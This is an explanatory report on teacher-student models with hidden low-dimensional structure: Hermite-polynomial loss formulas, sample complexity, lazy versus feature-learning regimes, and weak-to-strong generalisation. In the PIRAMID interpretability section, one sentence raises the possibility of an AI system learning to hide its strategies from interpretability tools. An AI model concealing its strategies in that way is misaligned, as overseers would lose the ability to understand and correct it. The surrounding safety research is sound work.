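# Teacher-student models with a hidden low-dimensional structure, and what they show about how neural networks generalise

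## What is a teacher-student model with a hidden low-dimensional structure?

A teacher-student model is a mathematical setting for studying how neural networks learn from examples. A fixed function, the teacher, assigns a label to every input. A neural network, the student, adjusts its parameters until its outputs are close to the teacher's labels on a limited number of inputs. Because the researcher knows the teacher function, they can work out how far the student is from it at any point in training. This isn't possible for photographs or text, because no one can write down the true function.

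In the models treated here, the input is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and the label depends on only a few combinations of those numbers. This is the hidden low-dimensional structure. Whether the student generalises, meaning that it also predicts well on inputs outside its training set, depends largely on how well it learns which combinations matter. Statisticians have worked with such functions for decades. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, describe how machine-learning researchers have more recently used them to study how networks find useful structure in high-dimensional data.

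### The teacher

The input x is a vector of d numbers, each an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its label is

y = g(Ux) + noise.

Here U is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where r is much smaller than d. Its rows are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and together they span the hidden subspace. Multiplying x by U projects the input onto these r directions, and the link function g turns the resulting r numbers into a label. The noise is independent of x and may be zero. A teacher with one hidden direction is a single-index model. Its direction is written w*, and the label is g(z) with z = w*·x. A teacher with several hidden directions is a multi-index model.

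Many familiar problems fit this form. Taking g(z) = z gives linear regression, and g(z) = z² gives phase retrieval, which means reconstructing a signal from measurements that have lost their sign. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) lists parities (the sign of the product z₁z₂…z_r), intersections of half-spaces and polynomials among the multi-index cases. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* that even a deep network can be a teacher. The model is most informative when that network depends on only a few projections of the input.

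The Gaussian assumption matters because the inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, so only the labels carry information about where the hidden subspace lies. Real inputs have structure of their own, which changes some of the results.

When there are several hidden directions, only the subspace they span can be recovered, not the individual rows of U. This is because rotating the rows within that subspace and undoing the rotation inside g leaves every label unchanged. "Finding the hidden directions" therefore means finding the subspace, and r must be the smallest number of directions needed to express the labels.

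One teacher will serve as an example throughout: y = z², with d = 1,000 and no noise.

### The student and its training

The student is a network with two layers,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), summed over j = 1, …, m.

Each of the m terms is a neuron. Neuron j projects the input onto its own weight vector w_j, adds a constant b_j, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function σ, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The second-layer weights a_j then combine the neurons' results into one output. Montanari and Wang (2026) stress in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that the width m is generally unrelated to r. The activation function σ also need not resemble g.

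With d = 1,000 and m = 100, this student has 100,000 first-layer weights and 200 other parameters, so nearly all of its degrees of freedom are in the directions of the vectors w_j. In this setting, feature learning means that those vectors turn towards the hidden subspace. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions, with 1,000 neurons and one hidden direction. The weight vectors start out scattered over the plane and end up close to a single line.

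Training needs a loss, a measure of how wrong an output is. The usual choice is the squared difference (f(x) − y)². The training error is the average loss over the n training examples. The test error is the expected loss on a fresh input from the same distribution, which the researcher can estimate as precisely as desired by asking the teacher for more labels. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. (Some papers call this difference the generalisation error, a name that elsewhere often means the test error itself.)

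Suppose a student reproduces every training label of y = z², but its output on new inputs is independent of z. Its training error is 0. Its test error is at least 2, the variance of z², because no prediction independent of z can have a lower error. The gap between the two errors is therefore at least 2, and the student has memorised its examples without learning anything about the teacher.

Gradient descent lowers the training error in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. Full-batch gradient descent uses all n examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses one example or a small batch. One-pass SGD uses every example exactly once, so with one example per step, the number of steps equals the number of examples. In practice people usually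 make several passes, or epochs, over the same data.

The gap between training and test error depends on how many passes training makes over the data. During the first pass, every example is new to the network, so the loss on it just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test error. On a second pass it no longer is, because the weights already depend on the example and on any noise in its label. Montanari and Urbani (2025) write in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* that, under weak assumptions, the gap vanishes as long as training does not revisit data, while several epochs help in most applications but also allow a gap to open.

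### Overlap and weak recovery

The test error does not tell us directly whether a neuron has found a hidden direction. For that there is the overlap, the cosine of the angle between a learned direction w and the hidden direction w*:

ρ = w·w* / (|w| |w*|).

The value of ρ is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For y = z², only the absolute value of ρ matters, because w* and −w* produce identical labels.

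Training starts from random weights, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. Because a random start favours no direction, we can choose coordinate axes so that w* lies along the first axis. If w has length 1, its overlap with w* is then its first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. A typical overlap therefore has size about 1/√d.

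For d = 1,000, the typical overlap is 0.032, an angle of roughly 88 degrees. The chance that a random direction has an overlap above one half is less than one in 10⁵⁰.

A learner achieves weak recovery if, with probability tending to 1, the size of its overlap stays above some fixed positive number as d grows. This number may be small, but it cannot shrink with d, as the overlap of a random guess does. Strong recovery means that the overlap tends to 1. Both definitions describe what happens as d grows, so no single run at d = 1,000 can strictly meet or fail them, and experimenters have to choose a cut-off. Montanari and Wang count a run as a success when the overlap exceeds 1/2. For a hidden subspace with several directions, Bruna and Hsu require that even the worst-aligned direction within it have an overlap that does not shrink with d.

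### Hermite polynomials and the correlation formula

How does the loss depend on the overlap? The answer is unusually clean for Gaussian inputs, and it rests on the Hermite polynomials. The first four are

1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z.

Dividing the polynomial of degree k by √(k!) gives a normalised version, h_k, which satisfies E[h_k(z)²] = 1, where E is the average over a standard Gaussian z. These polynomials are also orthogonal, meaning that E[h_j(z) h_k(z)] = 0 whenever j and k differ, so different polynomials are uncorrelated. Ordinary powers of z are not all orthogonal. For example, z and z³ are strongly correlated, and the average of their product, z⁴, is 3. Subtracting 3z from z³ removes the part it shares with z.

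Any link function with finite variance is a sum of Hermite polynomials, g = Σ α_k h_k, where each coefficient α_k = E[g(z) h_k(z)] is the correlation between g and h_k. In the example g(z) = z², we can write z² = 1 + (z² − 1), so α₀ = 1, α₂ = √2 and every other coefficient is zero.

The simplest student is a single neuron that already uses the right link function and has to learn only the direction. Its output is g(w·x), the label is g(w*·x), and w and w* both have length 1. Bruna and Hsu derive the correlation between the output and the label in a few steps.

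Write u = w·x and v = w*·x. Each is a standard Gaussian number, and the average of their product is w·w* = ρ. Two such numbers always stand in the relation

v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) s,

where s is a third standard Gaussian, independent of u. So v is partly a copy of u and partly fresh randomness.

Next, we hold u fixed and average over s. The average of v is ρu, and the average of v² − 1 is ρ²u² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(u² − 1). For every degree k, the average of the Hermite polynomial h_k(v) is ρ^k h_k(u), so averaging keeps the polynomial's shape and shrinks it by a factor of ρ^k.

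Finally, expand both g(u) and g(v) in Hermite polynomials and multiply. Orthogonality removes every product of two different degrees, and what remains is

E[g(w·x) g(w*·x)] = Σ α_k² ρ^k.

The expected squared loss is therefore 2 Σ α_k² (1 − ρ^k), plus the variance of any noise. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) gives the loss in exactly this form.

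Although the vector w has d coordinates, the expected loss depends on them only through ρ. On a globe with w* at the north pole, the loss would depend only on latitude, and a random start at d = 1,000 would typically lie within a couple of degrees of the equator. Because no coefficient α_k² is negative, the loss falls all the way from the equator to the north pole, with no local minimum in between. The difficulty is that the loss can be very flat near the equator. How flat it is depends on the lowest degree k ≥ 1 with a non-zero coefficient, called the information exponent.

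For y = z² the correlation is 1 + 2ρ² and the loss is 4(1 − ρ²).

| Overlap ρ | Correlation | Expected loss | Fall in loss per unit of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 (typical random start) | 1.002 | 3.996 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 3.96 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.76 | 7.2 |

At a typical random start, the loss is within a tenth of a percent of its value at the equator, and its slope is about one sixteenth of the slope at an overlap of one half. For a linear teacher, y = z, the loss is 2(1 − ρ), which has the same slope everywhere, so a random start does not slow learning.

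A similar formula holds when the student neuron uses an activation σ other than the correct g. If σ has Hermite coefficients β_k, the correlation becomes Σ α_k β_k ρ^k. For a ReLU neuron and y = z², this is about 0.4(1 + ρ²), which has the same shape as before. A purely linear neuron has no Hermite degree in common with z², so its correlation with the label is zero for every w. The landscape is then flat, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Ben Arous and colleagues use nearly this case to show how a mismatch between student and teacher can make recovery impossible.

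With several neurons and several hidden directions, the expected loss depends on the overlaps between each neuron and each hidden direction, and between the neurons themselves. There are still far fewer overlaps than weights, but a downhill path is no longer guaranteed. Bruna and Hsu note that even when g is known, a student can get stuck because its directions are misaligned with one another inside the subspace.

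All of this describes the loss averaged over every possible input. Training a student on n examples gives only a noisy estimate of that loss, and near the equator the noise may be larger than the slope.

### How many examples would suffice in principle

If a learner knows g, has unlimited computing time and isn't restricted to gradient descent, it only has to find the hidden subspace. An r-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space takes r(d − r) numbers to specify, which is close to dr when r is small. In the running example, r(d − r) is 999.

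The learner could list finitely many candidate subspaces, dense enough that one lies within a small distance ε of the true one, then check each against the data and keep the best. The list is enormous, with a length that grows roughly like (1/ε) to the power dr. But the probability that a given bad candidate fits the data better than a good one falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed to rule out all the bad candidates is only about the logarithm of the list's length, which is proportional to dr. Bruna and Hsu include the dependence on accuracy and put the number of examples at order dr/ε². For a single hidden direction, *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the link function. If g is unknown, the learner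 must fit it as well, but once the learner has found the subspace, this is a problem in r variables, and the number of examples needed for it does not grow with d.

Nobody could run this procedure, because at d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 the list has on the order of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The count of dr describes how much information the examples contain, but does not establish how much of it a feasible algorithm can extract.

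The number of examples an efficient algorithm needs depends on the link function. For y = z², a spectral method, which builds a d × d matrix from the data and takes its leading eigenvector, achieves weak recovery once n exceeds d/2. At d = 1,000 that is 500 examples, fewer than the 999 unknowns, because weak recovery requires only partial alignment. Other link functions require far more. For y = z²e^(−z²), which looks much like z² near zero, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need at least on the order of d² examples, which at d = 1,000 is a million rather than a thousand. The number of examples needed can also grow faster than the number of hidden directions. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers that add up r separate neurons. When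 the neurons' activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree four, telling the individual neurons apart takes order dr examples in principle, but order dr² for the best algorithm in the efficient class the paper analyses.

Gradient descent on a neural network is an efficient algorithm that can come close to the limit, even though nobody designed it for these teachers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, prove that a two-layer student, trained one layer at a time, learns a broad class of polynomial teachers from a number of examples that grows almost in proportion to d.

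Even when the number of examples needed, n, grows only in proportion to d, the constant can be large. Montanari and Wang trained a single neuron by full-batch gradient descent on y = z², with d between 1,000 and 4,000 and 60 runs at each setting. From a random start, the runs began to succeed at around n = 6d, in line with the threshold they had calculated. At d = 1,000 that is about 6,000 examples, compared with 500 for the spectral method. When the neuron started from the spectral method's estimate, it needed about a fifth as many examples as from a random start.

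## Why study neural networks with a model this simple?

Montanari and Wang could compare 6,000 examples for gradient descent with 500 for a spectral method only because they knew w*. A researcher whose network generalises badly on photographs can't tell whether the examples held too little information, whether any fast algorithm would have failed on them, or whether another fast algorithm would have succeeded where gradient descent failed. Knowing the teacher lets the researcher distinguish between these explanations.

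In a teacher-student model, the lowest achievable error is also known. If the noise in the labels has variance 0.1, no student can have an expected squared loss below 0.1, so a student with a test error of 0.15 is 0.05 above the minimum. The researcher can set how difficult the task is, too. If they change the teacher from z to z² to z³ − 3z, rescale the labels to the same variance, and keep the inputs, network and noise the same, any change in the number of examples needed must come from the shape of the link function.

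For some link functions, such as z²e^(−z²), efficient methods need far more examples than suffice in principle. Bruna and Hsu describe the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can succeed when the number of examples falls between these two amounts. If a network fails in that range, a better optimiser probably won't help.

The model also makes training easy to follow. If the student and teacher each have four neurons and d = 784, the student has 3,136 first-layer weights. With the second layer fixed, its test error depends on only 26 changing numbers: the 16 scalar products between a student neuron's weights and a teacher neuron's, and the 10 among the student's own neurons. These scalar products are the overlaps before division by the vectors' lengths.

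The scalar products at one step of one-pass SGD determine their average change at the next, so the individual weights aren't needed. Each step moves each student vector by a multiple of the current input x. That multiple depends on x only through its projections onto the eight weight vectors, and on the label noise. The projections are jointly Gaussian, and the scalar products fix their variances and correlations. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that for smooth, bounded activations, a real run differs from the resulting equations by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d, over any number of steps proportional to d. At d = 784, their predicted test error closely matched single training runs.

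### Where the setting came from

In the 1980s physicists began to treat the training examples of a neural network like the random impurities in a disordered material, and to calculate how a typical network behaves when the numbers of examples and inputs grow together. In conference slides, Krzakala credits the teacher-student scenario to Carnevali and Patarnello (1987), Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989), and Gardner and Derrida (1989). In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla (1995) then solved one-pass gradient descent in two-layer networks analytically. Theirs was one of several papers from those years that derived the equations heuristically, and Goldt and colleagues gave them a rigorous foundation more than two decades later.

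The physicists wanted to know typical behaviour because worst-case guarantees are not very informative for large networks. Krzakala's slides give the standard argument, which starts from a bound on the generalisation gap based on how well a method fits random labels. If there are two equally likely labels and the network fits random ones perfectly, its training error on them is 0 and its test error is one half. The bound therefore allows a gap of one half on real labels too, the same as for a network that had learned nothing. Calculating the gap for a particular teacher avoids this problem, but the result holds only for that teacher and input distribution.

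Statisticians came to study hidden subspaces through a different problem. Given data with many variables and an unknown link function, they wanted to find a few combinations of the variables that would predict the label as well as the full set does. In 1991 Ker-Chau Li proposed sliced inverse regression, the first method for this problem according to *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression* (2023). It sorts the examples into slices with similar labels and averages the inputs within each slice. For Gaussian inputs, these averages differ from slice to slice only along the hidden subspace.

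The method cannot find w* when y = z². The slice near y = 4 contains equal numbers of inputs with z near 2 and z near −2, so its average is zero, as in every other slice. The spread still reveals w*, because within that slice the average squared projection is about 4 along w* and 1 in every perpendicular direction. In the same year, Cook and Weisberg published a variant that uses the spread. Bruna and Hsu trace several of the most sample-efficient modern algorithms back to Li's idea of reasoning from the label to the input.

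A physicist's teacher network with r neurons is a multi-index model with a known link function. Most current work combines the physics and statistics traditions. The learner is a network trained by gradient descent, and the link function is often unknown, as in statistics.

### What other solvable models leave out

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make the most ambitious recent case for such work. They argue that a theory of training is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics", and want it to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. Because anyone can record every weight and gradient during training, they see complexity as the obstacle to a theory. The first of their five lines of evidence is that solvable settings exist. These include multi-index models, deep linear networks and kernel methods, and they compare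 their role to that of the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics.

A deep linear network is a network without its activation functions, so it multiplies the input by one matrix after another. Its output is linear in the input but not in the weights, so training it keeps some of the complications of real training. A linearised network instead replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its initial weights, which makes the output linear in the weights but not in the input. This is called the lazy regime, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models comes close to it.

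| Model | What it keeps | What it leaves out | Result on y = z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | Many layers, saddle points, learning in stages | Every non-linear function of the input | At best predicts the average label, for a test error of 2 |
| Linearised network | Non-linear functions, accurate formulas for test error | Feature learning, non-convex training | Can learn z², but needs many more examples than a network that learns features |
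| Two-layer student with a multi-index teacher | Non-linear functions, non-convex training, feature learning | Depth, and the structure of real inputs | Neurons can turn towards w* |

The third model is more realistic but less general. Deep linear and linearised networks each have a single mathematical theory that covers many cases, whereas results for non-linear students depend on assumptions about the data and tend to isolate one mechanism at a time. Simon and colleagues write that each such model "captures a slice of fully nonlinear learning dynamics, yet no unified framework has emerged". The first open problem they list is to find a solvable model that is both deep and non-linear.

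### Does the model explain anything but itself?

Researchers chose Gaussian inputs, two layers and a small r because these make the calculation possible, so a result may reflect only those choices and nothing about networks in general. Physicists joke about their own habit of simplifying with the spherical cow in a vacuum, which appears in Krzakala's slides just before the teacher-student scenario.

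Simon and colleagues respond to a version of this objection, which is that the objects theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. They concede that building up to such models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for adjusting training settings as a network grows, methods for tracing outputs to training data, and new optimisers. This is a fair defence of theory, but they don't attribute any of these successes to multi-index models.

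A better reply for the teacher-student setting is that its calculations can contradict what people believe about networks. Several researchers had proposed that SGD by itself steers a network towards solutions that generalise, however many parameters it has. Goldt and colleagues tested the idea on students with more neurons than their teacher. The labels were noisy, the activation was sigmoidal (an S-shaped curve), and only the first layer was trained. For a small learning rate, the student's final error relative to the noiseless teacher is proportional to

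(m − r) + r/√3.

With r = 4, doubling the student from four neurons to eight makes this error about 2.7 times as large, because the extra neurons have no hidden direction to match and fit noise instead. Training runs matched the theory. When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers instead, still using SGD, larger sigmoidal students did better.

A claim about SGD in general has to hold in simple cases too, so this counterexample refutes the claim as stated, even though real inputs aren't Gaussian. That difference matters a great deal for positive claims. A mechanism that produces good generalisation in this simple model is only a candidate explanation of how a language model generalises until someone has looked for it in networks trained on real data.

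### A physics programme for interpretability

Some AI safety researchers want solvable models to check their methods. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the internal computations that produce a trained network's outputs. In 2026, Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), an AI safety organisation, launched a research division called PIRAMID to ground this work in statistical physics.

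PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* argues that a faithful explanation has to track the mechanism a model uses, not merely correlate with its behaviour. It adds that methods built around today's models may stop working when architectures change or when a system learns to hide its strategies. Every interpretation of a network also treats some of its structure as signal and the rest as noise, although random initial weights and random data shape all of it. Statistical physics has tools for deciding which aggregate quantities matter in such a system. PrincInt describes learning mechanics as potentially useful to its work, and according to *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, Simon presented it at the organisation's workshop in April 2026.

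One of PIRAMID's three teams builds synthetic datasets so that it can check whether a tool recovers the known true structure, which is also why theorists use a known teacher. Unlike plain Gaussian vectors, the data form sparse clusters of widely varying size, and a hierarchy of hidden variables determines the labels. The theory team plans to prove statements in idealised models, derive statistics of features or errors from them, and test those statistics in realistic networks. PIRAMID also wants each idealised model to pass "structural gates", which means it must include a specific kind of difficulty that current theories can't handle.

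So far this is mostly a plan. The theory team has a result on which test examples a network gets wrong together, but it is for a model with fixed random features. The team still aims to extend it to networks that learn features. PrincInt says the gap between tractable idealised models and real networks is a large part of what limits the theory.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The second use in safety research draws more directly on the teacher-student model. In 2023 Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 then outperformed GPT-2 on some tasks. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation, and it matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The literature calls the supervising model the teacher, but this report calls it the weak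 model because "teacher" already means the true function here.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a teacher with two hidden directions,

y = g₁(w₁*·x) + g₂(w₂*·x),

where g₁ has a linear part and g₂ doesn't, which makes the first direction easy to find and the second hard. They compare this to conversation in a foreign language: vocabulary is easy but specific to the task, while reasoning is hard but useful everywhere. The weak model starts from random weights, takes one gradient step on a number of examples proportional to d, and finds only w₁*. The strong model already has w₂* in its weights from earlier training. After one step on the weak model's labels, it is aligned with both directions.

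The strong model learned nothing about w₂* from the weak labels, so the proof in effect shows that one training step doesn't erase the information it already had. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that this setup gives the strong model the exact hard direction in advance and that the proof follows training for only one step. In their own analysis, the true function is a sum of single-index functions, one per task. For each task, the strong model starts with an s-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. It generates inputs that lie mostly in the target task's subspace, has the weak model label them, transforms the labels and trains by one-pass SGD. The number of examples it needs grows like s^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on d.

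Another experiment used d = 1,024, s = 128 and two tasks whose directions had an overlap of 0.3. After 10,000 steps, the target task's neurons that started in good enough positions had reached an overlap of about 0.95 with the target direction, and the other task's neurons had stayed where they were. Ordinary fine-tuning on true labels hadn't finished learning the target task after 20 million steps. By then it had moved neurons of the other task to an overlap of about 0.8 with the target direction, so the network was forgetting the other task.

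This comparison overstates the advantage of the weak model's labels. Ordinary fine-tuning used untransformed labels and inputs spread over all 1,024 dimensions, so much of the difference comes from better-chosen inputs and the label transformation. The theorem also does not guarantee that the strong model will find the target direction more accurately than the weak model did. In this analysis, the strong model surpasses the weak one by keeping its other abilities, and Awano and Suzuki leave open whether training the second layer would preserve them.

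A strong model can also outperform the weak model that supervises it on the task itself, even without learning features. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks with fixed random first layers, where the strong model is wider than the weak one. In the best case, the strong model's error scales as the square of the weak model's, so halving the weak model's error cuts the strong model's to a quarter. For other targets and stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

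When to stop training also matters in networks that learn features. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a weak linear convolutional network that supervises a strong non-linear one. When data are plentiful, the strong model corrects some of the weak model's wrong labels early in training, but they observed that training for too long can make the strong model worse again. Burns and colleagues had also found that they needed to stop training GPT-4 early, before it began to copy its supervisor's mistakes.

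## Why do networks that learn features need fewer examples than fixed-feature methods?

A fixed-feature method learns a weighted sum of functions of the input that were chosen, or drawn at random, before any data were seen. A two-layer network with a frozen first layer is one example, and a network that trains all its weights behaves almost identically if those weights barely move. With d-dimensional inputs, these methods generally need about d^p examples to learn a polynomial teacher of degree p, even when the teacher depends on a single direction. A network whose first layer turns towards that direction can need far fewer, and for many teachers, analysing a single gradient step is enough to explain why.

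### The lazy regime and the neural tangent kernel

The lazy regime rests on the straight-line approximation to a network around its random starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how much the output on x changes when the corresponding weight changes. In the two-layer student, the entry for a_j is proportional to σ(w_j·x), and the d entries for w_j are proportional to a_j σ′(w_j·x) x, where σ′ is the derivative of the activation. These functions of the input depend on the random starting weights but not on the labels. As long as the approximation holds, training is linear regression with these entries as features.

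The result of that regression depends on the features only through their scalar products,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

This function is the neural tangent kernel. It acts as a similarity measure between two inputs, because the trained network's output on x is its starting output plus a weighted sum of K(x, x_i) over the training inputs x_i.

Whether the linear approximation holds depends mainly on the scale of the output. The student can be written as (c/m) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x). Moving every w_j a distance δ in a helpful direction changes each of the m terms by about δ, and so changes the output by about cδ. If training has to change the output by about 1, δ must be about 1/c. The error of the linear approximation is then at most about cδ², or 1/c. With c = 1, the weight vectors have to move a distance comparable to their own length. With c = √m, which keeps the output of a randomly initialised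 network at a constant size, the movement shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, and training becomes lazy. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) stress that lazy training results from the choice of scale, and that infinitely wide networks can also learn features.

Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment that shows both cases, with 200 student neurons, three teacher neurons and two-dimensional inputs. At c = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew and gathered around the teacher's directions. At c = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, ran a similar comparison at d = 512 and trained both networks until their training losses were below 0.001. Only the network with the smaller output scale had aligned its neurons with the teacher,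 so we can't tell from a low training error whether a network has learned features.

### Counting polynomials

Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. For a very wide, fully connected network of any depth, the neural tangent kernel therefore depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them, so rotating both inputs together leaves it unchanged. This symmetry is why lazy training needs many examples.

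A monomial of degree p is a product of p input coordinates, with repeats allowed, such as x₁x₂³ when p = 4. In d variables there are (d+p−1 choose p) of them, or about d^p/p! when d is large. Even a teacher with one hidden direction, such as (w*·x)⁴, generally contains every monomial of degree four when expanded. Someone who knew the form of the teacher could work out all the coefficients from the d numbers in w*, but a rotation-invariant kernel method can't use that relation between them.

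The kernel predictor is a weighted sum of n functions, one per training input, so the degree-p parts of all the predictors it could produce span at most n dimensions of a space with about d^p/p! dimensions. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere, which in high dimensions is close to the Gaussian case. Any rotation of the training set is then as likely as the original, so the method can't favour one degree-p polynomial over another (once their lower-degree parts are removed). On average, it can capture at most a fraction n/(d^p/p!) of the variance of any of them. This limit holds even if the weights are chosen with knowledge of the teacher.

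*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a sharp version of this result. If n is smaller than d^(ℓ+1) by even a small power of d, no rotation-invariant kernel method has a lower test error than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on complicated functions, achieves that error once n is also somewhat larger than d^ℓ. The theorem applies to each teacher individually, not just to the worst cases.

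For a single hidden direction, the remaining error is the sum of α_k² over all degrees k above ℓ, where α_k are the Hermite coefficients of the link function. The test error therefore falls in steps as n passes d, d², d³ and so on. For z³ − 3z, a kernel method does no better than predicting zero until n reaches about d³. The running example, y = z² with d = 1,000, has 500,500 monomials of degree two, whereas Montanari and Wang's single neuron began to succeed at around 6,000 examples.

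Ghorbani and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, a lazy network with far fewer than d³ neurons can't fit the degree-four part of a teacher at all. At d = 100, the network would need about a million neurons to fit that part, even if the teacher is a single neuron.

A kernel method can get around the lower bound in two ways, both of which supply the feature learning that a fixed kernel lacks. One is to give the method features that already lie in the hidden subspace, but this requires knowing the subspace. The other is to let the kernel change with the data, for instance by rebuilding it from the average gradient outer product, a matrix that measures how strongly a predictor responds to each input direction.

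### The first gradient step

Suppose that the student's neurons start in pairs with equal w_j and opposite a_j, so that its initial output is zero. For the squared loss, the first gradient step then moves w_j, up to a constant factor, in the direction

a_j E[y σ′(w_j·x) x].

This is an average of the inputs, each weighted by its label and by the slope of the neuron's activation there. It is also a_j times the gradient of the correlation between the neuron's output and the label. For a single hidden direction, that correlation is Σ α_k β_k ρ^k, where β_k are the Hermite coefficients of σ. Differentiating it term by term gives the part of the step that points along w*:

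a_j (α₁β₁ + 2α₂β₂ρ_j + 3α₃β₃ρ_j² + …) w*.

Here ρ_j is the neuron's initial overlap, about 1/√d in size. If the labels have mean zero, the remainder is a smaller component along w_j. The linear term in the bracket is of order 1, the quadratic term is of order 1/√d, the cubic term is of order 1/d, and each subsequent term is smaller by another factor of √d.

Apart from the factor a_j, the linear term is the same for every neuron, so the step adds a rank-one matrix, built from the second-layer weights and the direction w*, to the m × d matrix of the neurons' weight vectors. Ba and colleagues prove that this rank-one matrix closely approximates the whole first step when n, d and m grow in proportion and both the teacher and the activation have a linear part. The singular values of the random starting matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, fill a continuous band.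 Above a certain step size, the rank-one addition pushes one singular value out of the band, as a spike, and the corresponding direction has a non-zero overlap with w*. Below that step size there is no spike, and the overlap between w* and the direction with the largest singular value tends to zero.

Even with several hidden directions, the linear term points along a single vector, E[yx]. For y = z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂², for example, this vector is proportional to w₁* + w₂*, so all the neurons' weights move along the same line. To find more than one direction in a single step, the network has to use the quadratic term.

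*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) does this by first subtracting the best linear fit from the labels. The leading term for neuron j is then proportional to Hw_j, where H is the d × d matrix of the teacher's average second derivatives. The teacher varies only within the hidden subspace, so H sends every vector into that subspace. The neurons start from different random vectors w_j, so the vectors Hw_j point in different directions. If H has rank r, they span the entire hidden subspace, and the step adds a spike of rank r instead of rank one.

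### How large the batch and the step must be

In practice, the gradient is an average over n examples. Each input has length about √d and points mostly in irrelevant directions, so averaging n of them leaves noise of length about √(d/n). A linear signal of order 1 exceeds this noise when n is larger than about d. A quadratic signal has order 1/√d, so it needs more than about d² examples, and a signal of degree k needs about d^k.

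The weaker the useful part of the gradient, the larger the step size has to be. The student's output has a factor 1/m in front, so the useful part of the gradient for one neuron is of order 1/m times the entries just listed. Moving the neuron by an amount comparable to its own length therefore requires the step sizes below.

| Lowest degree in the teacher (k) | Useful gradient per neuron | Batch size needed | Step size |
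|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/m | d | m |
| 2 | 1/(m√d) | d² | m√d |
| 3 | 1/(md) | d³ | md |

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that these batch sizes are sufficient and necessary for a single step, up to logarithmic factors. If n is smaller than d^k by a factor of d^δ, for any fixed δ > 0, the fraction of each weight vector that lies in the hidden subspace tends to zero. They also confirm that when the teacher has a linear part, one plain step finds only one direction, however large the batch.

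The neurons must move far because the second layer needs features that are nonlinear in z. If a step adds only a small multiple ε of w* to w_j, the neuron's output changes from σ(w_j·x) to approximately σ(w_j·x) + εσ′(w_j·x) z, and the new term is only linear in z.

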